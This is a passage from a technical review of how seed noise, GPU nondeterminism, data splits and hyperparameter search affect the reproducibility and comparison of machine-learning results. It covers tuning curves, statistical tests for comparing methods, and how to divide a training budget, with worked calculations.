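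Summers and Dinneen attribute this to the instability of training, which magnifies a small difference until its original size hardly matters. In one experiment they changed a single parameter by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The changed network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points, but over 100 such runs the final accuracy varied roughly as much as it did with any other source of variation.

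Fixing only some of the seeds therefore removes very little noise. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) reported that the standard deviation of accuracy with fixed seeds was 74% of the standard deviation with different seeds, and attributed that share to the GPU. But the share should be calculated from variances, which gives about 55%. If training is as unstable as Summers and Dinneen found, making the GPU deterministic would leave most of the variation in place as long as the seeds still changed.

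Results can vary greatly even when the seed is fixed. Lin and colleagues trained their trading program five times with the same seed on the same device, after checking that runs with the same seed began with identical parameters. Its return over the test period, relative to a passive benchmark, ranged from −83 to +307 percentage points. This range was 70% as wide as the one they saw across 100 different seeds.

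Software libraries offer deterministic modes that fix the order of the arithmetic but run more slowly, by around 15% according to Summers and Dinneen for the library they tested. Coakley and Gundersen used these modes and checked that every machine in their cluster got the same accuracy from one pass of training with the same seed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of PyTorch, a widely used library, say that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and release, but generally not across GPU types or software versions. Bouthillier and colleagues saw results change with the GPU model and the PyTorch version, and one of their five tasks was never fully repeatable despite their efforts.

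Deterministic training is essential for finding out which source causes the variation, but not for measuring the total, since anyone who trains the model on a GPU without it will also face the noise that remains when the seed is fixed. Training twice with the same seed and comparing the scores is a quick way to check for this noise.

### Data, initialization and search compared

The founding measurement of search noise alongside the other sources is the 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues, which took about eight years of GPU time. They chose five tasks:

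- classifying the small pictures in CIFAR-10;
- labelling each pixel of a photograph with the object it belongs to;
- judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, with BERT;
- judging whether one piece of text follows from another, also with BERT, on a dataset of only about 2,500 examples;
- predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system, with a small network.

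For each task, they set the hyperparameters to reasonable values and varied one source of variation at a time, using 200 seeds for each. To vary the data, they used the bootstrap: they drew each training set at random with replacement and tested the model on examples that were not drawn.

They then held the training seeds fixed and repeated the search. They ran random search, Bayesian optimization and noisy grid search 20 times each per task, with up to 200 trials per search. The noisy grid search moved each end of a hyperparameter's range by at most half the spacing between grid points.

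Data sampling caused the most variance. Parameter initialization generally caused less than half as much. The order of the training data caused about as much variance as initialization, as did the three search methods on average. A source with half the variance of another still has 71% of its standard deviation, so none of these sources is negligible. Most papers that report error bars vary only the initialization, so they omit the larger variance from data sampling and the similar variance from hyperparameter search.

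Much of the data noise comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model's true error rate is $\tau$ and it makes independent errors on $n$ test examples, the measured error has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}$$

At an error rate of 10%, the binomial standard deviation of the measured error rate is 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 test examples and 0.30 points for 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the binomial formula with the bootstrap results on three classification tasks, and the two agreed reasonably well.

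They also found that the total noise was about as large as a typical improvement from one published record to the next on these benchmarks.

The figure for search noise applies to fairly easy searches. The tasks had two to four hyperparameters to tune, and the researchers chose ranges that included values already known to work well. In most cases the spread between searches stabilized before 50 trials, so a longer search would not have reduced it. Bouthillier and colleagues doubt that this holds for more complicated search spaces, such as those that also include the network's architecture.

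Raste and colleagues also found, on four tabular datasets, that results varied more with the data split than with the training seed. They trained each model with 50 different seeds on one data split, then with one seed on 50 different splits. On a bank's records of a million home loans, the accuracy measure for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a range of 0.004 across seeds and 0.017 across splits. For a neural network, the ranges were 0.010 and 0.019. The difference was smaller for the neural network, which has more random steps in its training.

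### Studies that repeated the search

Raste and colleagues also studied search noise, on a dataset of simulated telescope signals. They combined ten training seeds with ten data splits and ran a new random search of 500 trials for each of the 100 combinations. The spread of results did not differ substantially from the spread with hyperparameters tuned once.

Repeated tuning may well add a little variation that is hard to see next to the effect of the split, though ten seeds is too few to be sure. Their comparison relies on ranges, which tend to grow with the number of runs, and the earlier experiment had 50 runs per source. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) doesn't have this problem. With repeated tuning, it was between 1.3 and 2 times as wide for all four algorithms when the training seed varied, but narrower for all four when the split varied.

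Koster and Sigrist (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting*, comparing search methods on 59 datasets. They repeated each randomized search with 20 search seeds on each of five data splits, mostly with 135 trials per search. They fixed the training seed so that only the search varied, and they describe the resulting uncertainty as "almost negligible".

That is true of how the search methods rank on average, which is what they asked, but we can infer little from it about a single search on a single dataset. Their error bars are for an average over 20 seeds and either 36 or 23 datasets, depending on the type of task. If the noise is similar and independent across datasets, averaging over 36 datasets and 20 seeds makes it $\sqrt{36 \times 20} \approx 27$ times smaller than it is for someone who tunes one model once.

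Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, repeated hyperparameter searches with different seeds for two models that generate artificial patient records. With searches of up to 150 trials, the same model performed better whichever search seed they used, but each model's own performance varied with the seed. The stable ranking depended on scoring candidates on full-size generated datasets, which was more robust than relying on a validation set that could be small.

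In a smaller example, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searches over training examples for a language model instead of hyperparameters. Three independent searches led to scores of 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69, and the best competing method scored 40.54. Even the worst of the three is more than a point ahead, so the gain is unlikely to come from one lucky search. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the search noise. Their standard deviation is 0.33, and the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.17 to 2.1.

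How much the seed matters relative to the hyperparameters also depends on which configurations one looks at. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, hyperparameters caused most of the variation across the whole search, but among the top quarter of configurations, the seed had about as large an effect. A search chooses its winner from this top group, where chance matters most.

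### Tuning once or tuning every time

Researchers who compare two methods usually want to know how well each performs on average across everything that can vary. Bouthillier and colleagues describe two ways to estimate this average.

For each of $k$ repeats, the ideal estimator draws a new data split and new seeds, runs a complete search of $T$ trials, trains a model with the winning configuration and tests it. This takes about $k \times T$ training runs. A faster estimator runs the search once and then trains the winning configuration $k$ times with new splits and seeds, which takes $k + T$ runs. On one task, 100 repeats took 1,070 hours with the ideal estimator and 21 hours with the faster one.

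The cheap estimator's weakness is that all $k$ results share one search. If that search happened to pick a poor configuration, every result is too low, and further repeats can't correct the error. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the average correlation between results that share a search. The variance of their mean is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

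For the ideal estimator, $\rho$ is zero and only the first term remains, so the variance approaches zero as $k$ grows. The variance of the lower-compute estimator never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

With $\rho = 0.3$ and $k = 50$, the variance is $0.02\sigma^2 + 0.294\sigma^2 = 0.314\sigma^2$, about the same as with three independent repeats ($1/0.314 \approx 3.2$). Ten repeats would already be equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3.

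The usual error bar understates this uncertainty. Dividing the standard deviation of the 50 results by $\sqrt{50}$ gives about $0.12\sigma$, because results from one search vary less than results from different searches. The true uncertainty is $\sqrt{0.314}\,\sigma \approx 0.56\sigma$, almost five times as large.

The formula also explains the counterintuitive finding that varying more sources of randomness between repeats makes their average more precise. Each result is the sum of a shared part, which is the same in every repeat, and a part that changes. Averaging reduces only the part that changes. If a researcher varies only the initial parameters, the effects of the data split, the data order and the search all belong to the shared part. Varying the split and the order as well moves their effects into the part that changes. The variance of a single result stays the same, but $\rho$ falls.

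Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much it helps to vary more sources of randomness by running the low-compute estimator 20 times with up to 100 repeats each. When they varied only the initialization, which was the most common practice at the time, 100 repeats were worth at most about two ideal ones. When they varied only the data, the repeats were worth between 2 and 10. When they varied everything except the search, the repeats were worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task. The highest value was for the protein task, where search noise was already small. Varying everything except the search takes no more compute than varying the initialization alone, so there is little reason not to do it.

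The 2 at the bottom of the range corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.5, where only more searches will help. A compromise is to run a few searches and retrain each winner several times. With $\rho = 0.3$, five searches with ten retrainings each give a variance of $0.3\sigma^2/5 + 0.7\sigma^2/50 = 0.074\sigma^2$, which is what between 13 and 14 independent repeats would give. If each search has 200 trials, this compromise takes 1,050 training runs, compared with 250 for one search and 50 retrainings, and about 10,000 for 50 complete repeats.

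### Testing whether one method outperforms another

Once the results are in, someone still has to decide whether method A is better than method B. Bouthillier and colleagues propose to base the decision on $P(A>B)$, the probability that A scores higher than B when each runs once. The test has four steps:

1. Train A and B in $k$ pairs. Both members of a pair use the same data split and, where it makes sense, the same seeds.
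2. Count the share of pairs in which A scores higher. This is the estimate of $P(A>B)$.
3. Draw $k$ pairs at random with replacement, compute the share again, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The condition on the lower end guards against mistaking chance for a difference, and the one on the upper end against accepting a real difference that is too small to matter.

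If the noise is normal, independent and equally large for both methods, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.674 \approx 0.95$ standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, A has to be about 0.29 points better. The two configurations discussed earlier, with true accuracies of 90.2% and 90.0%, differ by only 0.2 points, so the better one wins only 68% of the time.

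The upper condition is fairly lenient because it only requires 0.75 to be a plausible value. An interval from 0.55 to 0.80 passes even though the true value could easily be 0.6. More runs narrow the interval, so a small but real advantage might pass with 30 pairs and fail with 500.

A researcher needs 29 pairs to keep both false positives and missed improvements at 5% when the true probability is 0.75. Smaller advantages require more pairs, about 180 at a probability of 0.6 and more than 700 at 0.55.

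Bouthillier and colleagues tested their rule on simulated results with the noise levels from their five tasks, and compared it with two common alternatives:

| Rule | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | About 10% | About 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs, with a fixed threshold | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

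Averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than looking at one because the rule accepted A only if its average was ahead by about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. An average of 50 runs can detect much smaller differences, but a fixed threshold doesn't use that precision. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that a t-test controls missed improvements better because it sets its threshold from the noise and the number of runs. The table is therefore a good argument against fixed thresholds, but it doesn't show that the new test is better than a t-test.

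The new test's error rates also stayed reasonable when the simulated results came from the estimator that needs less compute. This isn't guaranteed, because a single unlucky search can still shift all of one method's results in the same direction.

Pairing helps most with the data split, which tends to affect different methods in the same way. When Raste and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals using ten different splits, the same three splits gave the lowest errors for all four algorithms, and another split gave the highest. If A is tested on an easy split and B on a hard one, part of the difference between their results comes from the splits. Sharing the seed for the initial parameters helps much less when A and B are different kinds of network, because the same random numbers are then assigned to different parameters.

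Lin and colleagues used the same probability, without pairs, to test whether their trading program picked shares better than chance. They compared 100 trained models with 200 random portfolios that traded about as often. Before trading costs, a trained model beat a random portfolio with probability 0.520 (95% interval 0.441 to 0.600), which fails both conditions of the test. The interval is more informative than just reporting that the difference was not significant, because it rules out a large advantage but not a modest one.

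The probability that A wins does not reflect the size of its wins or losses. A forecasting model that beats its rival with 80% of seeds would pass the test with enough runs, even if it failed badly with the other 20%. Models with occasional disastrous runs, like some of the forecasters that Coakley and Gundersen trained, need a separate check of their worst scores.

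## Choosing a search algorithm and the number of trials

Which of two methods performs better can depend on how many trials each gets. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tuned logistic regression and a convolutional neural network (CNN) to grade sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, using 50 random-search trials for each. The best CNN scored 40.5% on the validation set and the best logistic regression 39.8%. Reporting only those two scores would hide the fact that logistic regression has the better expected result with fewer than ten trials.

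Readers can tell which advice applies to them only if a paper states the number of trials. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated how many random-search trials it would take to match some published results. Four models from a paper on predicting whether one sentence follows from another needed between 2 and 20 trials, and with more trials all four scored well above their published accuracy. A question-answering model called BiDAF needed 55 trials, or about 18 days on a GPU. Its developers may have used less GPU time, since they probably tuned by hand, but someone using random search to tune the model on new data should expect to need roughly 18 days.

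### The best of k trials

In a random search, every trial draws its configuration independently from the same distribution, so the scores are independent too. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single trial scores $y$ or lower. The best of $k$ trials scores $y$ or lower only if all $k$ of them do, so its distribution is

$$F_k(y) = F(y)^k$$

A tuning curve plots the mean or median of this best score against $k$. The median is the score $y$ at which $F(y)^k = 0.5$, so $F(y) = 0.5^{1/k}$. The median best score is therefore at the 50th percentile of single-trial scores after one trial, the 93rd after 10 and the 99.3rd after 100.

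In random search, the chance that $k$ independent trials all miss the top 5% of the search distribution is $0.95^k$, which first drops below 5% at $k = 59$. So 59 trials have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, however many hyperparameters there are. Reaching the same chance for the top 1% takes 299 trials.

Random search with 59 trials has a 95% chance of finding a configuration in the top 5% of the ranges the researcher chose to sample. If those ranges are so wide that only 1% of configurations train well, 59 trials have a 45% chance of finding one. If the ranges leave out the good region, more trials won't help. The top 5% is also based on observed scores, so it will include some ordinary configurations that scored well because of their random seed.

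Good configurations are more common for some models than for others. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this for small language models of different sizes. The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. It therefore takes 37 random trials to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration for the smaller model, and 10 for the larger one.

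Too few trials can also hide a pattern. The same researchers fitted a curve that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data, using the best configurations found for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 configurations per size, they could see no relationship, and with 16 they still could not estimate it reliably. With 64, the relationship was clear but the estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate.

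### Two tuning curves that cross

Suppose method A's scores are spread evenly between 86% and 90%, and method B's between 70% and 92%. B's best configuration is better than A's, but most of its configurations are worse. For scores spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the expected best of $k$ trials is $a + (b-a)\,k/(k+1)$, which gives:

| Trials | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
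| 1 | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| 50 | 89.9% | 91.6% |

A study with four trials per method and a study with 20 would usually reach opposite conclusions, each correct for its own budget. At 20 trials, B is ahead by more than a point on average, but a single search with each method still puts A ahead by chance about 12% of the time.

Computing time can be a better measure of budget than the number of trials when the methods differ in speed. In the film-review example, a CNN trial took 39 seconds on a GPU and a logistic regression trial took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so logistic regression could run about 25 trials in the time the CNN took for one.

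Dodge and colleagues found curves that cross more than once when they compared three ways of representing words in another sentiment classifier. With less than two hours of computing, simple word vectors did best. With about six hours to a day, adding vectors from a language model called ELMo and leaving ELMo unchanged worked better. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo did best. An earlier study had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, which was right for the middle of this range of computing budgets.

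### Estimating the curve from one search

It might seem that plotting a tuning curve requires many repeated searches, but Dodge and colleagues estimated it from one. Sort the $B$ scores of a random search from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(B)}$, and treat them as if they were the whole distribution. The chance that the best of $n$ draws is $v_{(i)}$ or lower is then $(i/B)^n$, and the expected best score is

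$$\hat{V}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

With three trials that scored 80, 85 and 90, the expected best score from two trials is $(1 \times 80 + 3 \times 85 + 5 \times 90)/9 \approx 87.2$. This calculation uses existing scores, so it requires no extra training, but the curve stops at $B$ trials.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate is too low on average whenever $n$ is above 1. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, and a repeated trial adds no new chance of a high score. Their alternative averages the best score over all sets of $n$ different trials. In the example, the three possible pairs have best scores of 85, 90 and 90, which average 88.3. In a simulated comparison of two text classifiers with 25 trials each, the original formula's bias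 was large enough to put the worse one ahead on average for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

Bootstrapping the observed scores from 50 trials gave 95% intervals that contained the true expected best score from 20 trials only about 70% of the time. The bootstrap can't draw a score higher than the best one observed, and the expected best depends heavily on how often such higher scores occur.

In reply, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, showed that removing the bias makes the estimate more variable. When $n$ equals $B$, the unbiased estimate is the best score observed, so one lucky trial determines it. In simulations with 30 trials, the original formula had the lowest mean squared error. They then took 100 real trials each of a CNN and a simpler linear classifier, and drew searches of 15 to 30 trials from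 them. The unbiased estimate picked the wrong model more often. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is a good reason not to choose an estimator on bias alone.

The choice of formula seems to matter less than the small number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from Tang and colleagues' data. In one sample, the better classifier overtook the other after 13 trials by the unbiased estimate and after 20 by the original. In the other sample, it never did so by either estimate, and neither curve showed that there was too little data.

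They therefore put a confidence band around the whole curve:

1. Sort the scores of $n$ random-search trials. If the score distribution is continuous, the value of $F$ at the $i$-th lowest score follows a known distribution, $\text{Beta}(i,\, n+1-i)$, whatever the model.
2. Take an interval from each of these distributions, wide enough that all $n$ intervals hold at once with the chosen probability, such as 95%.
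3. Extend the intervals to the scores in between, using the fact that $F$ never decreases. This gives a band around all of $F$.
4. Raise both edges of the band to the power $k$ and read off the medians, which are the limits for the best of $k$ trials.

In 1,024 simulated searches, the bands contained the true curve as often as they should have. Lourie and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because a band for the mean is useless unless the scores have known limits.

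They used the bands to compare two language models, DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, with 48 trials each. As a rough guide, they call the evidence weak if, over a substantial part of the curve, one model's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other model's estimated curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap. By this standard, they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 was better at every budget.

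The bands need about $6.25k$ trials to put an upper limit on the first $k$ at 80% confidence, so 48 trials are enough for only the first seven or eight. With 48 trials, a researcher can't rule out that roughly 8% of the search distribution scores higher than anything seen so far. Eight new trials would have about an even chance of hitting a region that large, and the data don't limit how high the scores there could be.

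### The noisy quadratic

To extend a tuning curve beyond the data, a researcher must assume something about the shape of $F$. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) derives a shape for the end of $F$ with the best scores. The argument is easiest to follow for a loss, where lower is better.

Assume at first that training has no randomness. At the best configuration, the loss has no slope, since a slope would lead to something better. Close to that point, the loss rises with the square of the distance, like the bottom of a bowl. A configuration whose loss is within $\delta$ of the best can therefore be at most a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ away in any direction that matters. If $\gamma$ directions matter, the region of such configurations has a volume proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$. Random search samples a small region about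 evenly, so the chance of a loss of $y$ or lower is

$$F(y) = \left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2}$$

Real training also adds seed noise. If the noise is normal, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every configuration in this region, the observed losses follow what the researchers call a noisy quadratic distribution. It has four parameters:

- $\alpha$ is the average loss of the best configuration in the search space.
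- $\beta$ is the loss at which the noise-free formula reaches 100%. The closer it is to $\alpha$, the more trials land near the best loss.
- $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which can be much smaller than the number being tuned.
- $\sigma$ is the seed noise.

How quickly random search improves depends largely on the effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$. Without seed noise, the gap between the best loss found in $k$ trials and $\alpha$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-2/\gamma}$. Doubling the number of trials cuts the gap to a quarter of its size if $\gamma$ is 1, to half if it is 2, and to 71% if it is 4.

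Lourie and colleagues tested the theory on three models, with 1,024 random configurations of each:

| Model | Task | Hyperparameters tuned | Share of trials where the theory holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33M | Predicting web text | 6 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3 | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 57% |
| ResNet18 | Classifying photographs | 8 | 34% |

The fitted curves stayed within the 95% confidence bands for the observed scores. The regions where the theory holds are also large enough to be useful, because in all three cases a random search is more likely than not to reach the region within two trials.

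The effective number of hyperparameters was only 1 for DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor, and 2 for ResNet18 with one setting held fixed. It was also 2 for two other image classifiers, one much older and one newer, with the same search space, which suggests that the number depends more on the search space than on the network's design. But in their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that it fell towards 1 as language models grew.

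The 2025 study tested the assumption about noise by retraining eight ResNet18 configurations, from poor to best, 128 times each with different seeds. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configuration. Seed noise was about 0.12 percentage points for the six better configurations and higher for the other two. This supports treating seed noise as equal when comparing two good configurations of the same model. But the retraining covered only one image classifier, and many of the forecasting models that Coakley and Gundersen trained had scores that were far from normally distributed.

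In the last test, the researchers tried to predict the rest of a search from its first part. For each model, they drew 48 of the 1,024 trials, fitted the noisy quadratic to the better scores, and compared its 80% band with one computed without assuming a particular shape. That second band had no useful upper limit after eight trials. The noisy quadratic's band continued past 48 trials and contained the true curve wherever the other band did. Its central estimate was mostly a smoother version of the usual one, so the noisy quadratic mainly helped show how uncertain the curve was. The researchers made only one draw per model, which is too few to establish how often the extrapolated bands contain the true curve.

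The noisy quadratic can also help check whether a search was thorough. If the best scores don't follow the distribution, the search probably didn't get close to the optimum. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues applied this check to two versions of the transformer, the standard language model design, which differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. The version that rescales before each layer (pre-norm) produced scores that readily fitted the distribution. For the other version (post-norm), only the very best scores fitted, even with about 500 configurations at each of the two smaller sizes. This is consistent with its reputation for being hard to tune.

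The method applies only to random search, because it needs independent trials from a fixed distribution. It also needs a threshold for where the good region starts. The researchers judged by eye which threshold was the loosest that still gave a good fit, so two people could choose different thresholds and get different bands from the same trials.

The results also depend on the search distribution. The fit works best if the search samples each hyperparameter evenly on a suitable scale, such as a logarithmic one for the learning rate, and the ranges must contain the optimum. Narrowing the ranges around good values makes any method look easier to tune. $\alpha$ is the best loss only within the chosen space. A search over Adam's learning rate with epsilon fixed at its default could fit the noisy quadratic well but miss the better configurations that Choi and colleagues found by tuning epsilon.

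### What grid, random and Bayesian search depend on

In grid search, the number of trials limits how many values of each hyperparameter the grid can try. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that with 60 trials and six hyperparameters, a grid can try only about two values of each, while random search tries 60. If only one hyperparameter matters much, the grid's result depends on which two values the researcher happened to pick for it.

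Random search doesn't require the user to choose a grid spacing, but its result depends on the seed and on when the user stops it. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) adds that random search is harder to reproduce than grid search and may skip some options of a categorical hyperparameter. With five equally likely options and ten trials, there is a 48% chance that at least one option is never tried. If there are only a few options, dividing the trials evenly among them ensures that each one is tried.

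Bayesian optimization has the most settings of its own. The user has to choose the initial configurations, the statistical model that predicts scores, and the acquisition function, which is the rule for weighing a good predicted score against high uncertainty. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) describes this as moving the tuning problem up one level.

Lindauer, Feurer and colleagues (2019) tuned these settings in *Towards Assessing the Impact of Bayesian Optimization's Own Hyperparameters* to see how much they matter. They ran three versions of Bayesian optimization, each with 15 to 24 settings, for 100 trials on 26 test problems. Some problems were artificial functions, and others simulated the tuning of real classifiers and small neural networks. Tuning the settings separately for each problem substantially improved all three versions and slightly changed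 their ranking. On the artificial functions, fewer than six settings accounted for the improvement. For example, one version drew half its configurations at random by default but did better when it drew 16% at random.

These gains are larger than a user could expect in practice, because the experiment used problems with a known best answer and trials that took almost no computing. When Lindauer and colleagues tuned on all but one problem of a type and tested on the remaining one, the improvement over the defaults was statistically significant in 5 of 9 cases. If researchers tune their own version of Bayesian optimization but leave a rival at its defaults, the comparison has the same flaw as one with an untuned AdamW.

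The initial configurations seem to matter less by the end of a search. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization*, compared searches started near the software's default values with searches started at random points, using three optimization programs, three types of model and five datasets. Starting near the defaults gave better scores early on, but the advantage soon disappeared. Of 48 comparisons of the final score, 10 favored the default-based start, 12 favored the random start, and 26 were ties.

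This is stronger evidence against a large advantage than against a small one. Only 22 comparisons weren't ties, so the default-based start would have had to win 16 of them to pass the significance test. The scores were also averages over repeated searches, so an individual search could still end at a different configuration when its starting points change.

Switching algorithms doesn't remove the effect of chance, since Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar average amount of search noise for all three algorithms. The choice does affect how many searches a researcher needs to estimate a tuning curve. One random search is enough because its trials are independent. Bayesian optimization takes repeated searches with different seeds, since each trial depends on the earlier ones.

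### When a comparison should fix the search algorithm

Researchers who want to know which of two models is better should tune both with the same algorithm. If they use Bayesian optimization for one and random search for the other, they can't tell whether the model or the search caused the difference. Lourie and colleagues recommend random search for this purpose, though they warn that it fails when too many hyperparameters matter. Bayesian optimization is more relevant if everyone who uses the models will tune them with it, but researchers should then use the same settings for both models and repeat the whole search. To compare search algorithms, researchers should keep the model and search space the same. Someone who only wants a good model to deploy can use any algorithm that finds one.

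Using the same search algorithm and number of trials for every model doesn't make a comparison completely fair. People have often spent years learning which hyperparameter ranges suit an established model, and in 2019 Dodge and colleagues saw no good way to count that effort.

Tuning a model with fewer trials, like tuning it less well, can explain why it loses a comparison but not why it wins one. Melis and colleagues tuned an older type of language model with 1,500 trials of Bayesian optimization, so a new model that loses to it after 50 trials may only have needed more trials.

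## Dividing a fixed budget between new configurations, repeated runs and longer training

Someone with computing time for 100 training runs can try 100 configurations once each or 20 configurations five times each. They can also start many runs, stop most early and train only a few to the end. Trying more configurations raises the chance of including a very good one, while repeating runs makes it easier to tell which one is best.

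### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose the true scores in a search space follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a single run adds normal seed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 draws and 2.51 for 100. On average, the best of $n$ single runs scores $m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above $\mu$.

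Part of that lead is luck. Real differences make up a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the variance in observed scores, and with normal distributions the same share of an observed lead is real on average. The lead therefore splits into two parts:

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_n \qquad\qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_n$$

The second part is the selection inflation, the amount by which the winner's observed score exceeds its true score because the search picked it for being highest. If each configuration runs $r$ times and the search compares averages, $\sigma^2/r$ replaces $\sigma^2$ in both formulas. For 100 runs and $\tau = 0.5$ points, this gives:

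| Plan | True gain, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Inflation, $\sigma = 0.5$ | True gain, $\sigma = 1.0$ | Inflation, $\sigma = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 configurations, 1 run each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 2.24 |
| 50 configurations, 2 runs each | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 20 configurations, 5 runs each | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 10 configurations, 10 runs each | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

When the noise is as large as the real differences between configurations, the first three plans find almost equally good configurations. When the noise is twice as large as those differences, running 20 configurations five times each works best. At that noise level, if 100 configurations are run once each, the selected configuration appears 2.8 points better than average but is only 0.56 points better.

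The normal distribution has no upper limit, so in this calculation a new configuration can always be better than the best so far. Real scores do have a limit, as in the noisy quadratic distribution that Lourie and colleagues fitted to random searches. With two effective hyperparameters, that distribution spreads the true scores near the best evenly up to a maximum. If all the true scores are spread evenly with the same $\tau$ of 0.5, the best possible configuration is only 0.87 points above average. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the true gain is then about 0.65 for 100 configurations run once and 0.70 for 20 run five times. Repeating runs now gives the larger gain, though it gave a narrowly smaller one at this noise level under the normal distribution. This is because extra configurations soon add little to the best true score, while noise can still produce ever higher observed scores.

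Repeated runs reduce only the noise from training. The error from a small validation set stays the same however many seeds a researcher tries, so reducing it requires other methods, such as repeated cross-validation.

### Real differences and seed noise in large experiments

The best split depends on how $\tau$ compares with $\sigma$ among good configurations. Failed configurations increase $\tau$, but a single run is enough to reject them.

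*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* has the largest set of measurements, from tuning up to ten algorithms on each of 114 datasets with about 200 trials per search. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the 731 algorithm–dataset pairs compared, or 83% without outlier configurations. Among the top quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were roughly equal, which is close to the $\tau = \sigma$ case in the table, though the researchers picked that quarter using the same noisy scores.

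They also checked how many trials a search needs. In continuous control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the algorithms took longer to reach the ranking they had after 200 trials. On Atari games, the ranking settled first, mostly within 10 to 25 trials, and the best score kept rising. They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a compromise.

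That seems reasonable for finding a good configuration, but some of the late improvement in the curves may be luck. The best observed score includes selection inflation, which in the normal model grows by about a fifth between 50 and 200 trials. The 200-trial ranking also comes from one noisy set of searches, so a ranking that agrees with it may still be wrong.

For the final comparison, the researchers averaged the top quarter of scores from each search instead of taking the highest, which reduces the effect of a single lucky run. In continuous control, the resulting rankings were close to those from separate runs with five seeds. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94 with one way of combining datasets and 0.83 with another.

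Whether seed noise is small depends on what it is compared with. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studies algorithms that learn from recorded data how to reach a goal, calls its seed variance small. The average variance ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0043 across the four environments, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate. That is small compared with the gap between good and bad configurations, but it could easily hide the differences among the best few. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, the median standard deviation across seeds was 2.3 points on one image dataset and 1.2 on another.

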